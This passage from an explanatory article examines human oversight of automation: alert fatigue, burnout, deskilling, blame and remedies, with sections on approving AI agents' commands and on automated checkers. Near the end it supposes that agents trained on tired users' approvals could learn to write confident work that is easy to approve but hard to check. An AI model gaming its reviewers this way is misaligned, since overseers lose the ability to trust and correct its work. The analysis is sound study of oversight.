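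How rare mistakes are also affects how much checking is worthwhile. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and checking each one properly takes 20 seconds, a programmer will spend about 56 hours checking prompts for each dangerous command they encounter. Whether that is worth the time depends on how much damage the command could do, which the prompt may not make clear.

### Mistakes that people can look up

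People are much better at catching mistakes when they can check an answer more quickly than they could work it out. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tested this on court files about unpaid debts in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). If the person being sued doesn't respond, the court can rule against them by default, but staff must first check that the company's papers meet the legal requirements. The files average about 55 pages.

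In one study, researchers built an AI assistant that judged each requirement and quoted the passage it relied on, with a link to the page. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some.

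| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The assistant helped most with facts buried in the file. A student who doubts a payment date can open the cited page and read it, whereas the doctors who doubted the AI could only listen to the same heart sound again. However, the students had up to ten minutes per case, while the Los Angeles court's own lawyers average four, so rushed staff might check fewer citations. Also, only 11 cases had defects so serious that the court should have refused them outright. Students working alone rejected eight of these, and students with the assistant rejected nine.

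In a medical trial that Sánchez reviews, fifty doctors worked through complicated written cases, half of them with access to the AI model GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access evidently failed to use a lot of the model's correct advice. Sánchez suggests that checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so doctors can't easily tell when to accept it. The trial did not test this explanation.

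Banks face the same difficulty with AI-prepared paperwork, but the evidence there is weaker. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey of 230 American bank professionals, 34% of whom chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements. The survey did not measure how many mistakes their reviewers miss. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave the example of an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. A reviewer with ten minutes could do about 1.5% of that work.

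## What does this work cost the people who do it?

Spending 11 hours verifying an AI agent's loan documents puts a strain on a person even if no mistake gets through. Researchers have studied this kind of strain most closely in doctors and nurses, who use electronic health records. This software holds patients' notes and produces many of the warnings, reminders and messages that clinicians have to answer.

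These studies usually measure burnout, which is chronic, rather than decision fatigue. The most common questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, covers emotional exhaustion, detachment from patients and a low sense of accomplishment.

### Burnout and health records

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic health records-related determinants of healthcare professionals' burnout and mitigation strategies*, pooled 41 studies of 54,443 health workers, most of them in the United States. Workers with greater exposure to electronic health records had 2.49 times the odds of burnout (95% interval 1.82 to 3.41). Leaving out outliers, small studies and studies with a high risk of bias lowered the ratio to 1.98. If 25% of the less exposed workers were burned out, a ratio of 1.98 would mean that about 40% of the more exposed workers were.

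The difference is large, but what it measures is unclear. Almost every American clinician uses electronic records, so many of the studies compared clinicians by whether they worked on records at home, how many messages they received or how frustrating they found the software. The studies' results also differed far more than chance would explain, which makes the average a poor guide to any one hospital.

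None of the 41 studies can show that using the software causes burnout, because each measured both at a single point in time. An exhausted doctor may fall behind and finish the notes at home, and may find the same software more irritating than a rested colleague does. A staff shortage could also cause both the late notes and the burnout.

Response rates ranged from 3.3% to just over 70% in the studies that reported them. If burned-out doctors were keener to answer, the surveys would overestimate how common burnout is, but the odds ratio would stay the same as long as this was equally true of heavy and light users. The ratio would be too high if doctors who were both burned out and angry with the software were especially keen to answer, which seems quite likely in a survey about software.

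### Messages that no person wrote

A doctor's electronic inbox contains both messages from people and notices generated by software. *Physicians' Well-Being Linked To In-Basket Messages Generated By Algorithms* (2019) counted the messages at a large Californian practice. The average doctor received 243 a week, of which 114 came from the software, 53 from colleagues and 30 from patients. Doctors who got more than the average number of software messages were 40% more likely to be burned out. Overall, 36% of the doctors reported symptoms of burnout, so if about half were above the average, the rates were roughly 42% for that half and 30% for the rest.

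In contrast, a later study, *Association of Electronic Health Record Inbasket Message Characteristics With Physician Burnout* (Baxter, Saseendrakumar and colleagues, 2022), analysed 1,453,245 messages to 609 doctors and found no significant association between burnout and the number, length or tone of the messages. About half of these doctors were burned out, so there were plenty of cases to analyse.

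The total number of messages may matter less than how many are worth reading. Doctors may mind a patient's question less than an automatic notice they don't need. But the 2019 result could also have arisen because doctors with sicker patients have more stressful work, and their patients' tests generate more notices. Neither study can settle this, because neither changed how many messages anyone received.

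The messages take time. *Physician Stress During Electronic Health Record Inbox Work* cites a 2012 study in which primary care doctors received about 56 alerts a day and spent an estimated 49 minutes on them, or 52 seconds each. It also cites a study in which doctors did 37% of their inbox work outside working hours. Sinsky, Shanafelt and Ripp (2022), in *The Electronic Health Record Inbox*, call the inbox an "after-hours second job".

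### Security alerts and violent posts

Security analysts have a similar queue. Software flags suspicious activity on a company's network, and the analyst decides whether it is an attack. For a study published in 2022, Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 analysts and interviewed 21. The analysts said that most alarms were false, and that many of these had correctly detected something unusual but legitimate, such as odd software that an employee was allowed to use.

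In 2015 Sathya Chandran Sundaramurthy and colleagues reported on six months inside a company's security centre, where a researcher worked as an analyst. They traced burnout to a vicious circle. Managers gave analysts with few skills little freedom, so those analysts had no chance to do creative work and did not gain new skills. If this is right, a long queue of alerts does most harm when the analyst isn't allowed to do anything else. Studies this small can't show how common burnout is among analysts, but they suggest that the number of alerts is only part of the problem.

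Content moderators decide whether posts flagged by software or users break a website's rules. Like people who review security alerts, they have long queues, but security alerts are seldom upsetting in themselves, while some of the posts show murder or child abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions.

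Studies of analysts are better evidence about the effect of volume than studies of moderators. Halving the queue would probably help an overloaded analyst, but a single video can traumatise a moderator even on a slow day. Many moderators face both disturbing material and a quota, so a survey that finds them distressed can't show how much the volume contributed.

### Supervising AI tools

In early 2026 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the main question was whether people had ever been mentally tired from using or supervising AI tools more than their minds could handle. Of those who used AI, 14% said yes. Because the question said "ever", a single occasion was enough for a yes, and respondents had to judge what caused their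 tiredness as well as report it.

Workers in the survey whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026). They may have had more demanding jobs to begin with, though.

Among workers who reported "brain fry", 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others. Even if brain fry caused that whole gap, it would raise the share of AI users who intend to leave by only about 1.3 percentage points (0.14 × 9), because only 14% of them reported it. BCG also sells advice on introducing AI, and it recommends training and redesigned jobs, which consultancies help with. Neither news report gives a response rate.

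Other companies' surveys conflict. InternetUA's *Замість полегшення — вигорання* (2026) reports a survey by Glean of 6,000 workers in the United States, Britain and Australia, who spent an average of 6.4 hours a week giving AI tools context, checking their answers and fixing their mistakes. Glean sells AI that draws on a company's own data, so it benefits from publicity about the time people lose explaining things to AI. Davison's *Frontline workers using AI less likely to burn out* (2026) reports a survey of 8,200 workers in ten countries by UKG, which sells AI software for managing staff. UKG's respondents work in person, in jobs such as manufacturing. Those who use AI may burn out less because they use it for small conveniences without having to supervise it, or because employers who buy new tools also treat their staff better in other ways.

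The academic survey by Wu and colleagues helps explain how AI could both relieve and strain people. Of their 203 developers, 83% said coding agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. Half of the developers reported both. The most demanding task was understanding and reviewing code they had not written. The survey has no response rate because the researchers recruited partly through open posts on social media. They also discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, careless, too fast or otherwise suspect.

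A job can get harder as the amount of work falls, because software tends to take the easy parts first. NL Times' *One-third of workers expect AI to make their jobs mentally harder* (2026) reports this worry among workers surveyed by TNO, a Dutch research organisation, although most expected little change. Suppose a clerk spends 350 minutes a day on 30 easy cases that take five minutes each and ten hard ones that take 20. If software takes all the easy cases and the employer fills the time with hard ones, the clerk will handle 17.5 hard cases in the same hours, with no easy cases to give them a rest between difficult decisions.

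Surveys can also miss strain that people don't notice. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, asked 20 computer science students to read short programs, with and without an AI chatbot. A small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every few seconds, and the students pressed a button as soon as they felt it. People respond more slowly to such a signal when their main task takes more mental effort. With the chatbot, the students responded 11.2% more slowly but did not rate the work as any harder. They were still 6.9% slower during a quiz afterwards, when they no longer had the chatbot.

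Half of the students had rarely or never used such tools, so practice might shrink the difference. Slower button presses also don't necessarily mean that people are exhausted. Still, the result suggests that people who say AI has made their work easier could be wrong about the effort involved. Ordinary offices don't yet have a more direct measure. Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Productivity*, had 21 developers at the software company SAP wear sensor wristbands for four days, but the readings added little to what the researchers could already tell from the task and the use of AI. One of the researchers works for SAP.

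### When software takes over the dull work

Automation can make people's jobs better when it takes over a task and doesn't need close supervision. In the BCG survey, people reported less brain fry where AI had replaced routine or repetitive tasks. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI reduced the reading workload enough to make a noticeable difference to a radiologist's week.

Randomised trials have tested software that offers some relief by listening to a consultation and drafting the doctor's notes. In a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 2025, 238 doctors received one of two products or worked as usual. One product cut the time spent on each note by about a tenth compared with usual practice, while the other made no clear difference. In a smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin, 66 clinicians reported less exhaustion when they had the software.

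These trials randomised who got the software, or who got it first, so they are much better evidence of cause than the 41 studies of burnout. But the clinicians knew whether they had the software, and those who had hoped for it may have rated their work more favourably once they got it. They also had to check the software's drafts, which is another task of approving a computer's output.

The benefit may not last if employers fill the saved time with more work. If the software saves a doctor 20 minutes a day, the clinic can add another appointment, and the new patient will bring more notes and messages. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study of a 200-person American technology company, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in which AI increased employees' workloads and led to more burnout. This was only one company, but it shows that a tool can speed up each task without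 shortening the working day.

### Losing a skill by not using it

People who let software do part of their job may become worse at doing that part themselves, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. *Ontological deskilling*, a 2026 article on medical expertise, describes the usual explanation. Doctors get less practice and fewer corrections when they delegate a task, and trainees may never do it often enough to learn it properly.

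The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, the software raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had adopted AI for colonoscopy. They counted only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before adoption and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

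The main objection is that the study was observational. It compared two periods, and something other than the doctors' skill may have changed between them. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the researchers' analysis took account of patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination matters too. In a Norwegian trial, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients whom they were monitoring after earlier polyps or cancer, and in only 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If 15 of every 100 patients had switched from the first group to the second, the detection rate would have fallen by six points with no loss of skill:

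0.15 × (56.4 − 16.0) ≈ 6.1

That trial also tested directly for loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
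|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high as before (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), while the estimate from the Polish study was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so both studies are consistent with a moderate loss of skill.

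The two studies may also have had different results for good reasons. AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it. Software helps doctors find small adenomas in particular, and the Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, where a loss of skill might appear first. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some did very few examinations in the last phase.

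Reviews published in 2026 disagree about how worried to be. Sánchez calls the Polish result an early signal and reports no other direct evidence, although the Norwegian trial had come out the month before Sánchez's search began. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* accepts that skills may decline. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* emphasises that AI can take over documentation, billing and scheduling, but notes concerns that doctors early in their careers may not learn essential skills.

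Patients could gain even if doctors lose some skill. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 14.4 points when it is on, as in the trial of 685 patients, and that relying on it lowers the rate by six points when it is off. Patients would then be better off on average as long as the AI is off in less than about 71% of examinations (14.4 ÷ (14.4 + 6)). These figures come from different hospitals, and the gain was zero for the experienced Norwegians, so the true threshold could be much lower. Whatever the threshold, a doctor who needs the software to do good work is less able to question it or to move to a hospital without it.

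### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for situations where the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 paper, Elish argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

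One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because of a light in the control room, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They then cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Early accounts blamed the operators, but a presidential commission also found serious faults in their training, their procedures and the design of the control room.

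Doctors who use AI could end up in a similar position. Sánchez points out that they may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

*Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen even when a product leaves the final decision to the doctor. A company sells its software as "decision support", but nobody could check all the factors behind a recommendation in the time a clinic allows. In practice the software then makes the decision, although the doctor signs it as their own. Cigna's medical directors were in a comparable position, but the patients sued the company rather than the doctors, so the person closest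 to the decision isn't always the one blamed.

The opposing view is that operators still have duties, even in badly designed systems. Someone who accepts a job as the last safeguard has promised to make a reasonable effort, and other people rely on that promise. Removing all responsibility from operators could also make the safeguard weaker, since some evidence suggests that people check a computer's advice more carefully when they have to answer for the result. And a company can be at fault for a bad design while its operator is also at fault for ignoring the job.

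Both views are easier to apply if we ask what the person could have done with the time, information and authority they had. The operator in Tempe could have watched the road, so she was partly responsible, even though Uber had made her lapse more likely and more dangerous. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their job with a misleading indicator light. A doctor who has a minute to approve a recommendation, and can't see what it is based on, is more like the Three Mile Island operators than the operator in Tempe.

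Sánchez reports advice from the ethicist Daniel Sokol that doctors should be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation without relying on the fact that the system made it, and should record their reasons. These records would protect careful doctors and reveal carelessness, but they would also add to the paperwork. Recording reasons for 40 recommendations a day, at 30 seconds each, would take 20 minutes, about as much time as note-taking software might save.

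## What reduces the fatigue and the complacency?

Fatigue and complacency have several causes, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. For example, rest won't help a doctor whose warnings are nearly all false, and an operator who hardly gets any alarms won't benefit from having fewer.

### Removing and ranking alerts

The obvious remedy for too many alerts is to switch some off. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, removed its software's warnings about intermediate drug interactions and kept those about severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after, with over 240,000 medication orders in each period.

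The share of orders that set off a warning of any kind fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Doctors accepted the warning and erased the order in 5.3% of cases before the change and 7.4% after it.

Doctors may have accepted a larger share of warnings after the change without paying more attention to them. When an interaction warning appeared on its own, they accepted 398 of 19,217 before the change (2.1%) and 175 of 4,461 after it (3.9%). Suppose that 4,461 of the earlier warnings were severe and that doctors accepted 175 of those. They would then have accepted 223 of the other 14,756 (1.5%). Removing those other warnings would raise the rate from 2.1% to 3.9% even if doctors treated severe warnings exactly as before.

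The warnings that the hospital didn't change are a better test, because doctors with less to read should have had more attention for them. Doctors still accepted 7.7% of warnings about duplicate drugs, and their acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Knight and colleagues didn't measure harm to patients, so their results can't show whether the change made anyone safer.

Removing the warnings still spared doctors about 22,700 interrupted orders. The time saved was probably small. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 alerts a month took about 71 hours of staff time, or 4.8 seconds each. At that speed, the Baltimore hospital would have saved about 30 hours in five months, so the main benefit would have to be fewer interruptions to doctors' concentration.

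A hospital can also keep an alert but stop it from interrupting. The University of Iowa did this with a reminder about medicines that doctors had put on hold for more than 48 hours. *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025) reports that clicks on the alert fell from 33,632 to 305 in six months. The typical hold lasted 81.5 hours before the change and 85.6 hours after it, not a significant difference, and staff did not report more safety problems. Staff can report only the problems they notice, but there is little sign that the interruptions helped. Similarly, *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* found no significant change in prescribing after a hospital removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month.

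These hospitals removed alerts that hardly anyone had used. It is harder to decide what to do about an alert that is usually useless but occasionally prevents a death. One option is to rank alerts by severity and make the most serious ones harder to dismiss. In 2009 Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. Doctors accepted 29% of warnings at the hospital that ranked them and 10% at the one that did not. For the most severe warnings the rates were 100% and 34%, but the 100% was guaranteed because the first hospital didn't let doctors override those warnings.

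Blocks can also hurt patients. In 2010 Brian Strom and colleagues reported a randomised trial of a near-total block on combining the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic that Pablo Garcia took. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of the blocks, compared with 14% of the alerts in the control group. Although the block changed doctors' behaviour far more than most alerts do, the researchers stopped the trial early because it had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

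Some needless alerts result from faults in the system. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists causes such as poor logic, incorrect medical content and two alerts with the same trigger. Correcting these faults is the safest way to reduce the number of alerts, because it removes no useful warnings. Control rooms have agreed limits on alarm rates, but hospitals have no equivalent, and the best number of alerts for a doctor is unknown.

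### Letting software clear routine approvals

Another option is to ask people to approve fewer of an AI agent's actions. In the simplest arrangement, the user or employer sets fixed rules, such as letting the agent read any file in a project but requiring it to ask before deleting one. A newer arrangement uses a second AI model to judge each action. Anthropic adopted this for Claude Code. Human testers of Claude Code stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

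When Anthropic introduced the automated check, it reported that the check had missed about 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and had mistakenly blocked about 0.4% of ordinary actions. The check did much better than the testers, although the two tests used different actions and Anthropic ran both.

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a person reviews whatever a check this accurate flags. The person will see about 41 of every 10,000 requests, which is few enough to read each one properly. But only about one in fifty of the flagged actions will be dangerous, so the reviewer could still learn to approve them without reading them properly, as doctors learn to dismiss warnings that are usually false.

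The check also introduces new errors. If it misses a dangerous action, nobody reviews that action, whereas a person who sees every request has some chance of stopping it. If the checker and the agent are similar models, the same misleading text in a file might fool both. People may also come to assume that an action is safe because no prompt appeared, which is another form of automation bias. Still, when reviewers miss more than four in five dangerous commands, even a flawed check can easily be an improvement.

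### Giving the task back to the operator

Operators who have stopped watching need something to do. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in a flight simulation like the one in their earlier complacency experiment. Software monitored the engines for three 30-minute sessions while participants did the other tasks by hand. For one group, the researchers switched off the software for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, so participants had to monitor the engines themselves. For a second group, the researchers did this only if participants had been missing too many failures. A comparison group kept the software throughout.

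In the first 40 minutes, all participants caught few of the software's failures. The two groups that then did the job by hand for ten minutes caught significantly more of them afterwards. Changing the division of work between person and machine over time is called adaptive automation.

The result is encouraging because the intervention was short and the improvement continued after the software came back on. But the experiment ended 40 minutes later, and the volunteers knew they were taking part in a study, so it can't show whether ten minutes at the controls would keep a plant operator alert for a week. Handing the task back to an operator at a busy time could also cause an accident, so the software or a supervisor has to choose a quiet moment.

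Regular manual work may also preserve skills, which matters if the operator has to take over. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. A programmer could do the same by writing part of each project without an agent. The approach would suit a radiologist less well, because patients would benefit from the software on every scan.

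Training can help if it includes the software's failures. In the 2008 simulated spacecraft experiment, Elin Bahner and colleagues let some participants experience wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked the software's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told it could fail, although some complacency remained.

### Planting mistakes for people to find

People miss rare things partly because they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect in radiologists, who missed 12% of cancers in a set of mammograms where half the women had cancer, and 30% of the same cancers when the researchers slipped them into ordinary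 screening work.

Airports therefore make threats less rare. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether they found or missed the weapon. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the method enthusiastically in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) but gives no figures for how much it improves detection. The best evidence is indirect and comes from Wolfe and colleagues, who found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards.

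An employer could plant harmless commands that look dangerous among an AI agent's requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment. If one command in 10,000 is really dangerous and the employer plants one in every 100, the programmer will see about 100 planted commands for each real one. But Wolfe's volunteers still missed 30% of their targets when targets appeared at a rate of one in 100. If the employer planted enough commands to make danger common, people would lose a lot of time to false ones.

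Planted mistakes may be more useful for measuring attention than for improving it. They show how many mistakes a reviewer catches, which an approval rate can't. The employer needs to plant many of them, because a reviewer who catches 15 of 20 scores 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted mistakes and miss real ones that look different.

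### Watching the driver

Car makers can measure attention more directly. Some cars check whether the driver's hands are moving the wheel, and others use a camera to track the head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car flashes a light, then sounds a chime, and may finally slow down. After the crash in Tempe, Uber went back to two operators in each test car and installed a camera system that alerted them when the driver looked away for too long.

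Such reminders change behaviour. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who each drove a partly automated Tesla for about a month. The car warned them thousands of times to keep their hands on the wheel. After the first week, they let the warnings escalate 64% less often, because they had learned to respond to the initial warning. But they could satisfy it by nudging the wheel, without watching the road. The Institute concluded that cars needed better safeguards to get drivers to pay attention as well as respond.

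Driver-monitoring cameras are harder to fool, though a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Since July 2026 every new car sold in the European Union has had to include a system that warns distracted drivers. It is too early to know how many crashes this prevents.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three kinds of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they rely on a computer's advice. Their 199 participants had to cut the carbohydrates in a meal by swapping an ingredient. Some had to answer before a simulated AI gave its suggestion, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these conditions followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation, but they still followed many. Participants gave the lowest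 ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought.

Later results have been mixed. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. In the heart-sound trial, there was no sign that answering first protected the doctors.

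A design that makes people more independent of an AI can also lead them to reject good advice. Suppose it raises their accuracy from 25% to 45% when the AI is wrong, but lowers it from 95% to 93% when the AI is right. If the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, accuracy rises by 4.6 percentage points (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 2). If it is wrong in 2%, accuracy falls by about 1.6 points. The design helps only if the AI is wrong in more than about 9% of cases, or if its mistakes do much more damage than the ones people make by rejecting good advice.

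Cognitive forcing makes the most sense when the person has useful knowledge of their own, the decision isn't urgent and the AI is often wrong. If an employer requires it for all of a hundred daily approvals, people will probably rush their first answers.

### Breaks and rotation

Rest helps people who watch for rare signals. Norman Mackworth found that volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching a clock hand for double jumps with half an hour of rest kept detecting the jumps about as well as at the start. In 2015 William Helton and Paul Russell found that rest restored performance in a similar task better than switching to other work did, which is some reason to prefer breaks to rotating people between tasks.

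The evidence from real jobs is less clear. European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. In 2020 Daniela Buser and colleagues tested professional screeners for an hour, with and without breaks, and found no drop in detection in either group. The 20-minute limit seems stricter than performance alone requires, although a one-hour test does not measure the effects of a month of night shifts.

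Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues ran a much larger test in English breast screening, where two people read each mammogram. Both readers usually go through a batch in the same order, so if their attention drops towards the end, it drops for the same women. The researchers reversed the second reader's order for half of the batches. Their trial, published in 2016, covered almost 1.2 million women, and the readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one. Any cancers missed because of tiredness within a batch were too few for reversing the order to make a noticeable difference. However, the typical batch had only 35 women, so the trial is weak evidence about how readers perform at the end of a long day.

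In 2022 Patricia Albulescu and colleagues pooled 22 samples from studies of breaks of up to ten minutes. People felt more energetic and less tired after the breaks, but their performance did not clearly improve overall. The Swedish triage nurses, too, judged callers much the same before and after a break. Employers have good reason to offer breaks for their staff's sake, but shouldn't expect them to make up for poor alerts or too little time.

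Rotation has less evidence behind it than breaks do. It limits how long one person does a dull or distressing task, and it can give people practice at work that software usually does. But each person who takes over has to find out what has been happening, and information can be lost in the handover.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in education, asylum and criminal justice. Under Article 14 of the Act, the company that provides such a system must enable overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The company must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before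 anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, delays them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety laws. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply.

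The standards will matter because the article is vague. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the article puts the duty on the provider, while the organisation using the system controls many of the causes, such as workload, training and whether reviewers have to answer for the result. A provider can warn about automation bias, for example, but can't give a clerk more than a minute per case. Another article requires the organisation to choose competent overseers and support them. It doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the requirement as including it.

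Awareness is also hard to enforce. One wrong approval doesn't prove bias, so an inspector would need to review many decisions and know which were right. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider calls it fair if the selection rate for each group is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If it picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. An overseer may still reasonably decide that the selection was fair, and nobody can then say for certain whether the overseer was biased towards the software.

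Providers might respond by only displaying a notice, or by encouraging so much distrust of the output that overseers reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and might include a checklist of causes and remedies. That would be better than a notice, but the mixed results for cognitive forcing show that the research has settled little so far.

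The EDPS paper focuses more on working conditions. It describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help they got. Job centre staff could change the result, but they had too much work and unclear guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned changes. The EDPS argues that reviewers need enough time, relevant expertise and the freedom to disagree without being punished. Where there are too many decisions to review, it accepts checking only a sample, but warns that this usually finds mistakes after they have done harm. It also suggests adding a second reviewer, who is most useful if they can't see the first reviewer's answer.

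### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, makes a more basic criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. He says the policies also do harm, because an agency can justify using a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can both blame that person.

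Green wants institutions to take on the burden instead. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works, and the public could review that justification before the agency adopted the algorithm. These requirements would have caught some of the failures described so far, because an agency that had to prove its reviewers could detect mistakes would find it hard to defend giving them a few seconds per case.

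But even weak reviewers can be useful. Green argues against using human review to excuse a bad system, which doesn't settle whether a decent system is better with or without a reviewer. People sometimes know things that software doesn't, as the call screeners in Allegheny County did when the tool showed the wrong scores. A person can also listen to someone who says the record is mistaken.

Review can be worthwhile even if people are bad at it. If dangerous commands are as rare and as costly as the machine failures in the earlier example, a perfect check is worth $10, and one that stops 13.6% of them is worth $1.36. For a programmer paid $60 an hour, a two-second click costs about three cents. If the interruption takes a minute of concentration, it costs a dollar, and the review is worth only 36 cents more than it costs. The calculation holds only if nobody makes the agent less safe because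 they think a person is checking it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives a further reason to keep people involved. Developers can't test every sequence of steps an agent might take, because agents are meant to choose their own steps, and some of those steps can't be undone. Somebody therefore has to be able to intervene while the agent works. Automated checks can do part of this job, but some cases will be untested for them too.

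### Do AI agents wear out their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can oversee agents well under current designs. They argue that companies build agents for speed and success, then leave users to follow a flood of plans, commands and explanations. They say that overseeing agents this way makes users stop reading, lose touch with the work and gradually lose the skills they need to judge it.

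Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired user who approves a confident summary without checking it rewards the agent for writing confident summaries. Later versions might then produce work that is easier to approve and harder to check. This is plausible, but they have not shown it happening.

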